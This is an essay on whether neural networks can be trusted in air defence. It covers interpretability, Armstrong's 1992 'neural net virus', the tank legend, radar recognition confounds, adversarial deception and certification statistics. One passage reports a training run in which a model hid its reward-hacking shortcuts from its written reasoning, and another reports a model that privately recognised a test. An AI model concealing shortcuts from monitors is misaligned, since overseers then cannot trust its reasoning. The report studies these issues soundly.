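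A network's mistake may be easier to reconstruct than an officer's, even when the officer testifies sincerely. With the recorded input and the frozen weights, investigators can rerun the network with the airliner higher or slower and see exactly what changes, whereas they can't put an officer back in the same moment, with the same fears, to decide again.

People have a clearer advantage over networks in that their mistakes are easier to anticipate. Officers share a language and much of their experience with those who train and supervise them, so a supervisor can often guess what will confuse a tired or frightened officer. Dix described a network's intelligence as "alien" and its failures as often odd and unpredictable, but said the same of ordinary software's failures. Institutions also limit the damage that human judgement can do by requiring a second signature, allowing appeals and setting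 fixed rules. Dix suggested similar limits for networks, such as enclosing an unreliable one within firm rules or referring some cases to a person. That is feasible in air defence if time allows. A fixed rule could forbid the system to fire at anything in a civil air corridor, whatever the network's output, though an attacker might then use the corridor.

Officers also have a reason to take care because they know they may be punished, and a network does not. Whether a network's opacity excuses the people who deployed it is a separate question. No officer is fully readable, so full readability cannot be a requirement for every decision-maker. But a network may still be less safe to trust than an officer, because trust in officers rests partly on questioning, shared experience and the threat of discipline.

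### Whether a crew needs explanations at all

In *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), the philosopher Nathan Wood questions whether explanations help the people who use weapons, though he agrees that they help designers and troubleshooters. Many autonomous weapons in service contain no AI, and their crews manage by learning when the weapons work and when they fail. On this view, a crew needs to be able to predict the system's behaviour.

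The argument depends on how much control people keep. If a weapon operates without human supervision, nobody is there to read its explanations during the mission. Reading them beforehand doesn't help much, because nobody knows exactly what the weapon will encounter, and a list of every factor that might matter would be too long to use.

Explanations might help if a person can approve or stop each shot, but Wood argues that a short explanation may leave out the factor the system got wrong, while a full one takes too long to read and may require an engineer's training. A Patriot crew, for example, would have 30 seconds with the override time set to its maximum, and other targets would be in the queue.

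Explanations can also mislead. Wood cites an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which a program highlighted the parts of a dog photograph that had influenced it. The areas highlighted for the label "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as those for "transverse flute". Someone who saw only the husky highlights might take them as proof that the program understood dogs.

Wood would rather have each system work with a dedicated handler, as combat dogs do. Nobody can read a dog's mind, but a handler who has trained with one for years learns when it will and won't behave. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in the family dog, Buddy, including one for food Buddy hopes to find and another for food Buddy knows is there. A stranger with a written description of all six would still struggle to tell them apart. Wood fears that commanders will treat explanations as a formality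 and move crews between systems with too little practice on each.

The handler analogy is weaker in air defence than in most other kinds of war. A dog handler sees the animal do its real work often enough to learn from its mistakes, but an air defence crew may watch a network sort peacetime traffic for years without seeing a mass missile attack. The crew would get to know the network in conditions where errors are rare and do little harm, which might give them false confidence in how it would perform in such an attack. Simulated attacks would help only as far as they resembled real ones.

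Wood also cites the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser with the Aegis system, whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter in 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. Wood attributes the disaster to poor teamwork between people and machines rather than to difficulty understanding how Aegis worked. The case shows that a crew can make a terrible mistake even with software that experts could explain, but it does not show that opacity would be harmless.

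Wood's argument is strongest for the operator in the middle of an engagement. As Wood says, the designer still needs to be able to read the system's workings. The argument also does little for the certifier, who has to judge how a system will behave before any handler has had years to get to know it.

### Reading networks in 2026

Networks have since grown from a few dozen units to billions of weights, and researchers in a field called interpretability now study what happens inside them. The field's most ambitious aim was to explain a network's mechanisms in full, which would have answered the designer's complaint. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the AI company Anthropic has shifted its effort from that aim to work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*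 (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind.

Cammarata is more hopeful, and in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* offers the working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most individual units, even in models with trillions of weights. Earlier work had found units that seemed to do unrelated jobs, such as one in an image classifier that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata attributes this to weak tools and ordinary design flaws. Almost no units in that classifier's last layer had made sense, but after routine improvements to its design, at least 99 per cent were easy to interpret. Understanding individual units is not yet enough to predict what billions of weights will do together.

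Another approach is to translate a network's internal activity into English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe the internal state of another as text, and a third to reconstruct the original numbers from that text. If the reconstruction is close, the text must have carried much of the information. The method revealed cases in which the internal state of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 represented its situation as a test, but its output did not mention this. Training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings by other means.

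Unlike the networks of 1990, language models can also write out reasons for their answers, so an operator would no longer have to accept or reject a bare label. But the written reasons may omit what mattered, as an officer's account may. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives figures from a small training run that put pressure on the model's written reasoning and was not part of any production model. The share of the model's shortcuts (ways of scoring well without doing the task properly) that went unmentioned in that reasoning rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end. Mentions of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, while signs of them in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent.

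In a comparable run without that pressure, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts at about the same rate. Written reasons are therefore more informative when training has not shaped them, and someone approving a weapon would need to know whether it had. Even unshaped reasons may not be enough for long, since Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers would then have to rely more on inspecting a model's internal activity. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that many techniques for monitoring AI systems are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

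## How a network that passed its tests could still fail

A certifier who cannot explain a network's answers can still test them. In the summer of 1992, computer scientists on comp.ai.neural-nets, a discussion group on Usenet, the forerunner of web forums, argued about how much thousands of correct answers are worth without an explanation. William Armstrong of the University of Alberta maintained that a network could pass every test and still respond disastrously to an input nobody had tried. Armstrong (1992), in *Reducing Training time vs Generalisation*, directed this warning at people who used networks for safety-critical work in medicine, engineering and the military. The debate was about neural networks in general, not any particular weapon.

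### A network with a hole in it

Armstrong's example has one input, x, two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(40x − 10))

h₂ = 1 / (1 + e^(30 − 40x))

output = 40h₁ + 40h₂ − 40

Here h₁ and h₂ are the outputs of the two hidden units. The first unit is on (close to 1) when x is below 1/4 and off (close to 0) above that. The second is off below 3/4 and on above it. The output unit multiplies h₁ and h₂ by 40, adds the results and subtracts 40. At every whole number exactly one hidden unit is on, so the output is about 40 − 40 = 0. Between 1/4 and 3/4 both units are off, so the output is about −40.

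| x | First unit | Second unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | −0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.998 | 0.000 | −0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.500 | 0.000 | −20.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −40.0 |
| 0.75 | 0.000 | 0.500 | −20.0 |
| 1 | 0.000 | 1.000 | −0.002 |
| 2 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

Armstrong supposed that engineers train and test this network only on whole numbers, and that its specification requires an output within 0.002 of zero everywhere between 0 and 1. The output furthest from zero that they see is −0.0018, at 0 and at 1 (Armstrong's post drops the minus sign). At 1/2 the output is more than 22,000 times larger. If x were an aircraft's height in kilometres, the network would behave correctly at ground level, one kilometre and two kilometres, but its output would be wildly wrong at 500 metres. More training on the same data would not help, because backpropagation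 stops changing the weights once the error on the training set is zero.

Armstrong called this small network a "neural net virus". It could sit inside a much larger network and hardly affect the output except in one small region.

### Counting the tests

One more test, at 1/2, would have exposed the fault. Armstrong accepted that a fine enough grid of tests can make a network safe if its weights are bounded, because bounded weights limit how fast the output can change. In this network the limit is 400 per unit of x, which is the input weight of 40 times the output weight of 40 times 1/4, the steepest slope of the S-shaped function in each hidden unit. If the tests are 0.0005 apart, every input lies within 0.00025 of a test, so its output is within 0.1 of a value the engineers have seen. That takes about 2,000 tests between 0 and 1, which is easy.

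Exhaustive testing quickly becomes impractical as a network gains inputs. If each of d inputs can take L levels, testing every combination requires L^d tests. The toy network has three inputs, so at 1,000 levels each it would need 10⁹ tests, which would take about 17 minutes at a million tests per second. Armstrong's example had ten inputs at 1,000 levels each, which would require 10³⁰ tests and take about 30 million billion years at the same speed.

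Armstrong had made a related point in July, in the thread on the correctness of neural networks to which Lambert also contributed. A table that stores the right answer to each test case passes every test but is useless for any other input, so testing on a set of cases is never enough by itself. Storing the answers to every possible input is impractical, since even a picture of 32 by 32 black or white dots can take 2¹⁰²⁴ forms. The table argument applies equally to ordinary software, but a programmer can also read the code and reason about what it will do in untested cases. A reviewer can do little of that with a network's weights.

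Lambert suggested building several different systems and comparing their answers. Armstrong replied that seven systems voting by majority could still all be wrong together. The danger is greater if all seven learned from the same training set.

These arguments rule out exhaustive testing, but a sample of tests is still useful if a network's behaviour at one input reveals something about its behaviour at similar inputs. Armstrong's critics thought this was true of trained networks.

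### Whether training would ever produce it

David DeMers, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, agreed that training examples never determine what a network should do with other inputs. DeMers (1992), writing in the same thread as Armstrong's example, considered a network that takes the answers to k yes-or-no questions and gives a yes-or-no output. If its training set covers N of the possible combinations of answers, 2^(2^k − N) different functions fit the training data. Ten questions about an aircraft allow 1,024 combinations. Even if the training set covers 1,000 of them, 2²⁴ functions, or nearly 17 million, fit the data and differ only on the other 24 combinations.

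Training produces one of the functions that fit the training data, and DeMers thought it was usually a sensible one. A network with small random weights starts out smooth, and training adjusts it to fit the data. Armstrong had objected that continuity guarantees nothing, because a continuous function can vary by any amount between two training points. A proven limit on the function's slope would help, but finding a reasonably small one for a given network might be difficult.

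The next day DeMers called the example "completely absurd". Engineers normally start training with small weights, and training on whole numbers with outputs near zero would never raise those weights to 40. Armstrong had shown that training would leave the bad weights in place, but not how they could have arisen. Armstrong's training values support DeMers's objection, because a network that always outputs 0 misses them by no more than 0.0018, which leaves almost no error for training to correct.

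DeMers added that no method can guarantee a safe result without some knowledge of the true function. If engineers know that the output must stay within certain limits, they can build those limits in.

Scott Fahlman of Carnegie Mellon University then supplied the training set DeMers had asked for, one that would produce a wild value. Fahlman (1992) imagined data that stay at zero, rise a little, rise further just before a gap, and come down in the same way on the other side. A network with only two hidden units can fit the rising points only with the lower bend of its S-shaped curves, which keep climbing inside the gap, where no data constrain them. With more hidden units, the network could instead form a flat plateau across the gap, and Fahlman thought ordinary training was more likely to find that solution.

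Training could produce a wild output, although Fahlman had to arrange the data to force one. Fahlman also questioned the word "unsafe", since a large smooth swing may sometimes be the safer response. For example, an aircraft's controls should not turn it so sharply that the wings snap off.

### Remedies and their costs

Fahlman's first remedy was weight decay, which makes training minimise the error plus a penalty for large weights:

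E + λ × (sum of the squared weights)

Armstrong's network has four connections with weights of 40 or −40, so the sum of their squares is 6,400. A network that always outputs 0 has no penalty and a total squared error of about 0.0000066. With weight decay, it therefore scores better than Armstrong's network whenever λ, the multiplier on the sum of squares, is more than about one billionth. As Fahlman said, no fine control is needed, and nothing pushes a network towards a spike unless the data require one.

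In a later reply, Armstrong raised a better objection than the original example, pointing out that weight decay may also remove genuine peaks that have few examples in the training set. Suppose that recognising a rare type of missile requires weights that add 100 to the sum of squares. If λ is 0.01, the weight decay penalty rises by 1. If each missile the network gets wrong adds 0.8 to the error, the network will not learn the type from one example but will learn it from two. An air defence network would have the fewest examples of the newest enemy weapons.

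The second remedy was to clip the output so that it never leaves the range of values in the training set. This fixes Armstrong's example, since −40 would become −0.0018. But clipping does not help with a classifier, whose output already lies between 0 and 1, so it would not change an airliner's score of 0.9. More generally, Armstrong pointed out that clipping does not remove unwanted swings within the range, and believed that finding them all was an NP-complete problem, like assigning interceptors from different launchers.

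Fahlman also suggested fitting the data in separate pieces, which may miss patterns that extend across the whole range, or adding hidden units and training them to meet extra criteria. Armstrong accepted the first suggestion, with that drawback, but expected more units and layers to bring more problems. Much of this soon became routine advice. The newsgroup's list of frequently asked questions, maintained by Sarle (1997), devoted one of its seven parts to generalisation, with entries on overfitting and weight decay.

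Armstrong proposed dividing the inputs into regions and forcing the network to be monotonic in each, so that raising any one input could only raise the output or only lower it. Testing the two corners of a region where the output is lowest and highest then gives limits for every output inside it, even with ten inputs. Armstrong thought this was easy to do with adaptive logic networks, which are built from logic gates, but doubted that anyone could do it with ordinary backpropagation networks.

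The proposal needs the kind of knowledge DeMers had asked for. If suspicious aircraft fly either fast and low or slow and high, more speed makes a low aircraft more suspicious and a high one less so, so somebody has to decide at what height to divide the regions. The limits may also be too loose to be useful. If one corner scores 0.1 and the other 0.9, an aircraft between them could receive either label.

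The safe version was not ready either. In July a user, Mike Black, had removed 1 × 6 from a small multiplication table and trained Armstrong's existing software on the rest. For the missing product, the software gave about 35, while a backpropagation network gave between 5 and 7. Holmen (1992), in *Neural Nets and Brains*, repeated the test on the full tables and got 7. Armstrong explained that logic networks do not interpolate, and said the 35 might have come from a fault in how Black had coded the output. He added that the next version would drop a coding method that did not fit safe design. Holmen, a software engineer, said customers often worried about black boxes and were not reassured to hear that a network had worked last time.

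Armstrong's example proves that good results at the test points do not, by themselves, limit what a network does between them. It does not show how often trained networks go wrong there, and Armstrong expected wild values to be very rare after extensive testing. Armstrong did not oppose using networks in critical systems, and believed that with the right design they could be much safer than ordinary programs.

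Lambert thought networks should not be held to a standard of perfection, because a network that deals with the real world can never be completely reliable. Lambert asked whether it would be acceptable for networks to replace car drivers if fewer people died. A government asking the same question about air defence would need to know how often a network makes mistakes in war. It could estimate that from tests only if the test cases resembled the war.

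### The network that learned the weather

The best-known story about unrepresentative tests involves tanks. In the version in *Neural Network Follies* (Fraser, 1998), Pentagon researchers took 100 photographs of tanks hiding behind trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained a network on half of the photographs and locked the other half in a vault. The network then classified every photograph from the vault correctly. But when the Pentagon commissioned a new set, the network's answers were no better than chance. Eventually someone noticed that all the original tank pictures were taken on a cloudy day and all the others on a sunny one, so the network had learned to classify the photographs by the colour of the sky.

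Testing the network on the photographs in the vault could not reveal the flaw, because they shared it with the training set. Ten thousand more photographs from the same two days would not have helped. Armstrong's network, by contrast, fails only because nobody tested it on the inputs in between.

Fraser warned that the story might be apocryphal. *The Future of Neural Networks* (Lakra, Prasad and Ramakrishna, 2012) repeated it as fact, citing Fraser, but said the tanks had been photographed on the sunny day. The online essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many other versions, which differ in their details. Some are set in the 1960s, some in the 1980s and one in the 1991 Gulf War. In one the network detects shadows, and in another it detects the time of day. In the version told by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the laboratory had developed two rolls of film differently. In a 2002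 lecture at Rice University, the friendly tanks appeared in flattering portraits and the enemy tanks in blurred spy photographs. One person remembered hearing the story told about pigeons in 1984.

The earliest printed version of the story in the collection is a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, two critics of artificial intelligence, who called it a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus left that word out of a book published the same year. In *Detecting Tanks*, Kaufman rejected a suggestion that the story came from military images collected at Fort Carson in 1993, because the Dreyfus version is older.

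In a 2013 email, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin described a talk in Los Angeles in the early 1960s about a network that could detect tanks. He had suggested at the talk that the network was only telling bright pictures from dim ones, but he did not claim that anyone had confirmed this. Laveen Kanal recalled working at Philco-Ford in 1962 and 1963 on a layered network that recognised tanks in aerial photographs. It worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The team's image processing also removed overall brightness, which would have guarded against the mistake Fredkin suspected.

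The essay concludes that the failure probably never happened, and that people came to retell Fredkin's question as fact. This account is partly guesswork, and the classified reports leave a little doubt. But after decades of retelling, nobody has produced a named project, a report or a witness to the failed test. The story is therefore no evidence that a military network ever failed in this way.

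It can still illustrate a mistake that researchers have certainly made. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich's team photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. Bubbles formed differently on different days, and the network learned to recognise the bubbles. The essay argues that such errors are seldom ruinous in modern image recognition. In one 2011 comparison, a program trained to find cars in one collection of pictures scored 57 per cent on that collection and 36 per cent on another, a clear but not ruinous drop.

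### Radar networks that recognise the ground

Radar research has since produced a documented counterpart to the tank story. Synthetic aperture radar, carried by an aircraft or satellite, combines echoes from successive positions into a picture of the ground. For more than 25 years, researchers have tested their recognition programs on MSTAR, a public set of such pictures showing ten types of military vehicle. Modern networks score about 99 per cent on it. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained some networks on pictures with the vehicle blanked out and others on pictures showing only the vehicle. Shaya also ran the tests on ATRNet-STAR, a newer and larger set with 40 types of civilian vehicle.

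| Test pictures | Whole picture | Vehicle blanked out | Vehicle only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard test | 99.1% | 74.9% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, standard test | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes as in training | 96.8% | 75.6% | 94.7% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

On MSTAR, the network still scored 73.3 per cent with the vehicle blanked out and only a narrow frame of ground left around it. It had learned which patches of ground went with which vehicle. A network could score highly on the standard tests using the vehicle alone, but it could also do well without it. In new scenes, accuracy fell from 96.8 to 22.8 per cent. Hiding the background raised it by eight points, so the background was misleading the network.

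Researchers had known about the problem in MSTAR since 2004. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) traced it to background similarities between training and test pictures, which normally hide the fault. A larger model that other researchers had first trained on about 180,000 radar images did not solve the problem. With the vehicle blanked out, that model scored even higher than Shaya's main network, but in new scenes it scored 16.8 per cent.

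These networks classified vehicles seen from above, while an air defence radar mostly observes aircraft from below, so the figures do not apply directly to air defence, but the same mistake could occur there. If all the recordings of friendly aircraft came from a training range and all those of hostile aircraft from a spy ship's receiver, a network might learn to tell the two receivers apart instead of the aircraft. It would still pass any test that used more recordings from the same sources.

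### Scarce data and new tactics

War makes unfamiliar inputs more likely. Most of an air defence's recordings come from peacetime, when enemy aircraft are scarce and do not behave as they would in an attack. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) note in *SAIPAS* that large sets of labelled radar pictures are hard to obtain even for research, because collecting them is expensive and many operational ones are secret.

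An enemy can also change its angle of approach. Shaya trained networks on pictures taken from some angles above the horizon and tested them on pictures from other angles, always with the same amount of training data. When the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, average accuracy was 57 per cent. It fell to 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. Spreading the training pictures over more angles did not help. An attacker who comes in at an unusual angle could cause a similar loss of accuracy without knowing that the defence uses a network.

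The network did worst when its training pictures covered the test angle for only some vehicle types. When no type had training pictures within 45 degrees of that angle, its accuracy was 22.4 per cent. When most types had pictures at that angle, accuracy on the few that lacked them fell to 9.0 per cent, and the network classified most of those vehicles as types that had them. An air force is likely to have many recordings of its own aircraft and few of the enemy's latest, so a similar network might mistake the newest enemy aircraft for a familiar type.

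Simulation can fill some of the gaps. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes experiments with matched sets of simulated and real radar pictures, as well as pictures of unrelated objects and 7,200 images of random noise. Lambert had raised a similar test in 1992, when he asked what a network trained on handwritten characters would do with random patterns. He predicted that a network which can only sort inputs into preset categories would fail dramatically in the real world, and wanted networks to recognise when an input lay outside what they had learned. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) still lists unseen conditions, scarce labels, jamming and deliberate deception among the demands on target recognition systems.

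### An enemy who looks for the hole

Armstrong's argument that wild outputs would be rare assumed that nobody was looking for them. If a network misclassifies one aircraft in a million and tracks 10,000 a day, it will make about one mistake every 100 days in ordinary traffic. But an enemy who finds out which inputs cause the mistake can fly every bomber in a way that produces them.

The toy network shows how this might work. It scored the attack aircraft it was trained on (speed 0.8, height 0.2, echo 0.3) at 0.613. If the aircraft climbs to a height of 0.5, the score drops to 0.564. If it stays low but carries a reflector that enlarges its echo to 0.9, the score is 0.546. Doing both lowers the score to 0.496, below the 0.5 threshold, and the network labels the aircraft an airliner.

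Larger networks can be fooled by subtler changes to their inputs. In 2014 Szegedy and colleagues reported that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input could make an image classifier give the wrong answer. Researchers have since found such inputs, called adversarial examples, in many kinds of data, including radar. This weakens DeMers's argument in the 1992 debate, which doubted that ordinary training would produce wild values, because networks trained in the ordinary way badly misclassify some inputs that are very close to normal ones. They output a confident wrong label rather than a value like −40, so clipping cannot prevent the error.

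Lemeire and colleagues tested one form of deception by simulating metal reflectors on and around a vehicle. With four reflectors, they fooled a radar recognition network 69.1 per cent of the time, even though the simulated attacker did not know the radar's viewing angle. The attacker did know the network's inner workings, which a real enemy might learn only by capturing or stealing a copy. The researchers also report that nobody has yet physically demonstrated such an attack on a synthetic aperture radar.

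Other work has moved closer to electronic warfare. Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, designed a deception that resembles ordinary jamming, so an attacker could plausibly produce it with a transmitter. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026) deals with networks that identify the type of jamming a radar faces. Small changes hidden in the jamming signal can make such a network misidentify the jamming with high confidence, and the radar may then misidentify its target or lose track of it.

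An attacker can also deceive a system that uses hand-written rules. One who knew where Patriot's safe-passage corridor was could fly along it to earn points towards being classified as a friend. But the officers who wrote that rule could foresee the trick and change the corridor from day to day. With a network, the defenders have to search for weaknesses, as the enemy does. They can add each trick they discover to the training set, but if the enemy finds one first, their first examples of it will come from attacks the network has already misclassified.

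## Why testing and certification could not supply the missing confidence

Before a weapon enters service, someone has to decide that it has passed enough tests. In the 1980s American computer scientists publicly debated whether anyone could reasonably make that decision for a defence against ballistic missiles. Their debate was about programmed software, but engineers who later tried to certify neural networks also faced the problem that nobody can test such a system in the conditions it is meant for. These engineers also lacked a full statement of what the network should do.

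### The quarrel over missile defence software

In 1985 the software engineer David Parnas resigned from a panel that advised the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, the Pentagon's missile defence office, on computing for battle management. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, a set of short essays, gave the reasons. The essays argued that nobody could know beforehand how the enemy's warheads and decoys would behave. The software would have to run on a network of computers while the enemy destroyed parts of the network. The battle would be over before programmers could find and fix a fault. Above all, nobody could use the system under realistic conditions before the war it was for. Large programs normally contain serious errors when new, and people come to trust them only after users have run into those errors and programmers have removed them.

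Parnas wrote a separate essay about hopes that artificial intelligence would help. If the term just meant solving problems that used to need human intelligence, it named a goal but no particular method. If it meant rule-based programs modelled on human experts, Parnas expected them to make matters worse. Experts' rules are incomplete and sometimes contradict one another. Programmers then add a rule each time they find a case the existing rules get wrong, until nobody can predict what the program will do. This criticism was aimed at expert systems, and a neural network has no such set of rules.

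Congress asked its research agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, to examine the question. In *SDI* (1988), the agency judged that there was a significant probability, meaning one large enough to take seriously, that the defence would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. It defined catastrophic failure as a loss of at least 90 per cent of performance.

The agency also looked at why people trust other complicated systems. The American long-distance telephone network had become dependable after years of use and repair. Its engineers could predict how many calls would arrive in an hour, and a caller who lost the line could dial again. A missile defence would probably be used in battle only once, against an opponent trying to be unpredictable. Engineers had tested Safeguard, an earlier American missile defence, by firing one or two missiles at a time at a trial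 version on the Kwajalein range.

SDIO officials replied that the software problems were manageable and that the armed forces had fielded other systems, including the Minuteman missile and Aegis, without a complete test. The comparison with Aegis is weaker than it sounds because its crews track real aircraft at sea every day.

The *Statement on SDI* (1985), which survives in a computer directory labelled with the initials of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, denied that there was any limit of the kind Parnas described. It said that no principle of computer science rules out 10 million or 100 million correct lines of code, and cited as a success a telephone switching program of nearly 50 million lines. The statement is right that no such principle exists, but Parnas mainly worried about whether anyone could know that the code was good enough. The telephone example supports him on that point, because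 engineers could correct the program over years of ordinary calls.

The Eastport Study Group, the panel that Parnas had left, gave a more careful reply in its *Summer Study 1985* (1985). The group accepted that the software would contain errors and that nobody could test the whole defence except in a war. It told the SDIO not to expect artificial intelligence or program verification to be sufficient in itself. It proposed redesigning the defence so that the software had less to do.

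The panel pointed out that nobody had ever tested the whole American nuclear deterrent either. If a missile has hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect about 80 per cent of such missiles to hit in a war, because one missile's failure doesn't generally cause another's. The panel wanted a defence with the same property, made up of small groups of sensors and weapons that would fight largely on their own, so that tests of one group would show how the whole defence would perform. It found that tight coordination caused many difficulties in testing and, in some cases, would improve performance by only about 20 per cent.

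This inference works only if the groups fail independently. Suppose there are ten groups, each with a 1 in 10 chance of failing in an attack. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion. But suppose all ten run the same software, and each group's 1 in 10 chance of failure is the chance that the enemy has invented a decoy the software cannot handle. Then the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10. Ten copies of a trained network would likewise fail on the same inputs.

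Supporters of the programme took up the group's idea. *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989), a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that critics had wrongly assumed one giant program on a central computer, and that thousands of small interceptors, each with its own computer, would need simpler software. It also argued that simulated attacks would test the software realistically, because a computer cannot distinguish a simulated attack from a real one. That is true, but a simulation contains only the decoys and tactics that its designers thought of. The Office of Technology Assessment added that a simulator is itself a large program, and that proving it correct may be as hard as proving the defence software correct.

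The disagreement was partly about the purpose of the defence. In the 1990 thesis *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, Adams traced some of it to different readings of Reagan's promise to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Parnas took the promise literally. Danny Cohen, who chaired the Eastport group, thought that any progress towards missile defence would be a major accomplishment, and the group expected early versions only to make Soviet planners less sure of success. A defence with unknown reliability might still do that, but it would give the inhabitants of a city little reason to feel safe.

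### Nothing to check the network against

Both sides in this dispute could at least define a correct program. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center wrote that software is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. A specification is a statement, made before testing, of what a system must do for every input it may receive. Verification means showing that the system meets its specification.

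A specification for Patriot's identification routine can set how many points an aircraft gains for being in a safe-passage corridor, and a tester can check that the software adds them. A specification for the small network that distinguishes attack aircraft from airliners would have to give the correct label for every combination of speed, height and radar echo. Anyone who could write that specification could program the rules directly, without a network.

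Nabney, Paven and colleagues reached the same conclusion from the assessor's perspective in *Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications* (1997). They worked on a joint project of Aston University and Lloyd's Register, a company that certifies ships, industrial plant and software. They found that a network cannot be specified precisely when work on it begins, because nobody can tell in advance how well it will perform. They compared the program that trains and runs a network to a compiler, which turns a programmer's text into machine instructions. The network program is short, does not depend on the task, and can go through ordinary certification. The trained weights correspond to the compiler's output. In ordinary software, an assessor can trace that output back to the text a person wrote, but the weights can be traced back only to the training data.

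Programmed battle management also had this problem. The Eastport group noted that the armed forces had not yet worked out their requirements for a strategic defence, which had no clear precedent in military experience. The problem was milder there because programmers eventually have to turn a vague requirement into definite rules, which the builders of a network never have to do.

Engineers can specify parts of a neural network's behaviour. For instance, they might require that the network never label an aircraft hostile after it gives a valid coded reply, a rule that is easy to state and enforce. But such rules do not specify what the network should do in the case that made it attractive, when an aircraft gives no reply and fits no simple rule.

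Even a system that meets its specification can be involved in an accident. In *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications*, the robotics researcher Harper cites an Airbus A320 that ran off the end of the runway at Warsaw in 1993. Air traffic control had given the crew the wrong wind, the aircraft landed too fast, and its weight did not settle evenly on the wheels. The braking system did not engage until the weight was even, as its designers intended, because braking on unevenly loaded wheels can throw an aircraft off the side of the runway. Harper found no flaw in the design. Formal methods, which use mathematical logic to check software, can show that a program matches its specification, but Harper pointed out that they cannot show that the specified behaviour is right.

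### What 30,000 successes would prove

An assessor without a full specification can still test the network as a black box and count its failures. Someone must be able to judge after each trial whether the answer was right, but this does not require a rule that gives the right answer in advance. The reasoning comes from work on programmed software and applies equally to networks, since it does not depend on how the system works internally.

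Suppose a network fails in a proportion p of cases. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. An assessor who wants 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p needs enough trials that a network failing at that rate would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing them all:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, this gives 29,956 trials. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give rounded figures for several rates:

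| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without failure, 95% confidence | Trials without failure, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |

A single failure during testing raises the number of tests required from 30,000 to about 47,000. If the engineers respond by retraining the network, they must start the count again because the retrained network is a new one.

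Running 30,000 trials is possible. At one live firing a week it would take 577 years, but a computer simulating one attack a minute would finish in three weeks, and a radar near a busy airport might observe 30,000 real aircraft within days or weeks. The difficulty is ensuring that such trials are valid evidence of the network's reliability.

Trials count as evidence of reliability only if the inputs in service have the same distribution as the inputs in the trials, and Ladkin and Littlewood insist that this means identical, not merely similar. Suppose that 29,700 of 30,000 trials are airliners and 300 are aircraft flying mock attacks, and that the network gets every one right. Its failure rate in peacetime traffic is then very probably below 1 in 10,000. For attacking aircraft, the 300 trials rule out only a failure rate above about 1 in 100. If no trial included the enemy's newest decoy,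 the trials set no limit on how often that decoy will succeed.

Ladkin and Littlewood give an example of how a small difference in inputs can invalidate the inference. A piece of critical software has a maintenance mode, switched on by a particular combination of inputs, in which it stops doing its normal job. The records of its past use contain no such combination because nobody thought maintenance relevant. If a new customer's equipment occasionally produces that combination, the customer will see failures that could not have been predicted from the records, even though the inputs match the old ones in every other respect. In another case, a developer assured assessors that a product did not depend on satellite navigation signals, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a jammer. An air defence system has to expect jamming from the start of an attack.

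The trials must also be independent. A network that labels each of 30 passing aircraft 1,000 times produces 30,000 labels, but if it mistakes an aircraft on one radar sweep, it will probably mistake it on the next. If it labels each aircraft either correctly every time or wrongly every time, the evidence amounts to 30 trials, which can rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 10. Finally, someone has to notice every failure. An airliner's identity is easy to confirm afterwards in peacetime, but it may be hard to confirm after a battle because the wreckage may be at the bottom of the sea.

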